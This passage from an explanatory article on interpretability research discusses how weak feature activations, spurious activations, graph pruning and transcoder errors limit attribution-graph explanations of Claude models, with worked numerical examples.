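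They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 various kinds of information and asked it to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

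| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and the later features it drives | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using top examples to pick out the right feature was hardly better than guessing. Knowing what the features drive helped, but even with all the information, the right feature ranked between second and third on average in a group of five. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The researchers had also chosen features that looked alike, which makes top examples seem less useful than they usually are.

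Anthropic did not compare weak activations with strong ones, and the list of later features came from TWERA, which favours cases where those features are strongly active. A feature can also affect different later features depending on how strongly it activates. With a connection of weight 3, an activation of 10 contributes 30 and an activation of 2 contributes 6. If the later feature needs an input of 8, the weaker activation can trigger it only when other inputs add at least 2.

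Anthropic's researchers traced one case in which fairly weak activations seem to have affected an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress other features that make the model decline to answer. The familiar-name features are strongly active for Michael Jordan and much weaker for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When asked for one of Karpathy's papers, the model named one he did not write. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined to answer. The activations for Karpathy were weak compared with those for Jordan, but not necessarily compared with the features' maximum. Strongly suppressing the features is also a larger change than setting them to zero.

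### Spurious activations across languages

Another study considered whether small, meaningless activations could distort a finding about circuits. Anthropic had found that a text and its translation activate many of the same features. The overlap (the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either) grows as the texts get longer. This may be because the model understands a text better as it reads more of it, or because longer texts collect more meaningless activations.

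The second explanation could produce a large effect. Suppose every feature has a 1 per cent chance of firing by accident on any token, and the comparison counts a feature as active if it fires anywhere in the text. After 10 tokens, about 10 per cent of the features have fired, and two unrelated texts overlap by about 5 per cent. After 200 tokens, 87 per cent have fired and the overlap is 76 per cent.

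Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The first and last sentences of a paragraph have about the same length on average, so accidental activations should affect both equally. But the last sentences usually had more feature overlap than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they had less. Both results fit a model that builds up a more specific understanding as it reads.

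This preliminary result is good evidence that spurious activations do not explain the growth, though they may still make up part of the overlap at every length. The comparison counts each feature only as active or inactive, so it cannot show whether the additional overlap comes from weak or strong activations.

### What pruning and errors remove

A complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove most of it before reading it. They calculate how much each feature influences the model's output through all its paths, then keep just enough of the most influential features to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then prune the edges in a similar way. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features and one edge in 500.

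Pruning selects features by their influence, which, like attribution, depends on a feature's connections as well as its activation, so it does not specifically target weak activations. On 20 prompts, influence predicted the effects of ablation better than activation did.

The risk is greatest when many small contributions matter together. Suppose ten features each have 8 per cent of the influence on an answer and another 200 each have 0.1 per cent. Keeping 80 per cent of the influence retains the ten and removes all 200, although the 200 together have 20 per cent, more than any two of the ten. If the model uses those 200 to distinguish "Mary" from "Martha", the pruned graph will not show how it does so.

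Researchers can keep more of the graph, but it soon becomes hard to read. In one example, the standard setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, and raising it to 0.87 took 236 nodes.

Transcoder errors are a separate problem and may affect weak activations more. An unexplained error that contributes 0.8 to a feature's input accounts for 8 per cent of an activation of 10 but 40 per cent of an activation of 2. By the researchers' measure, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7 per cent of its target output unexplained. When the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace why it refused.

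The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added these explanations to the graphs. Attention between two tokens depends on pairs of features, one at each token, whose activations are multiplied together. A weak activation can therefore have a large effect if the other feature in the pair is strongly active.

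### Tracing one layer further back

The edges into Feature 3453 explain its activation on the restaurant review well. All of that activation comes from the sentiment feature, which is at its maximum, where its label is most reliable. On the Alcatraz sentence, the edge comes from a bridge feature at 0.2, where its label may be wrong. The co-author's argument implies that the analysis has only moved the gap in the explanation back one layer.

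Researchers can repeat the analysis for the bridge feature. Suppose a feature for San Francisco contributes 0.9, a feature for islands contributes 0.1, and the bias is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the San Francisco feature is near its own maximum, then feature 3453 fired on Alcatraz because the text is about San Francisco. If the San Francisco feature is also weak, they have to analyze its inputs too.

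Tracing inputs backward must eventually stop, because the earliest inputs are the prompt's tokens, which can be identified without top examples. The path back to them may also be short. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the tokens to the answer was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, which lets a feature write directly to many later layers, and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. But a path can end in an error term before it reaches a token, and a weak activation may have dozens of small causes with no main one.

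A complete trace explains only one activation on one token. To describe what Feature 3453 means at an activation of 2, researchers would have to trace a representative sample of its weak activations and check whether the same few causes recur. They would also have to record how strongly each cause was active, which CircuitLens leaves out of its groups. If a feature's weak activations usually traced back to the same tokens or strongly active features, researchers could explain the feature in that range.
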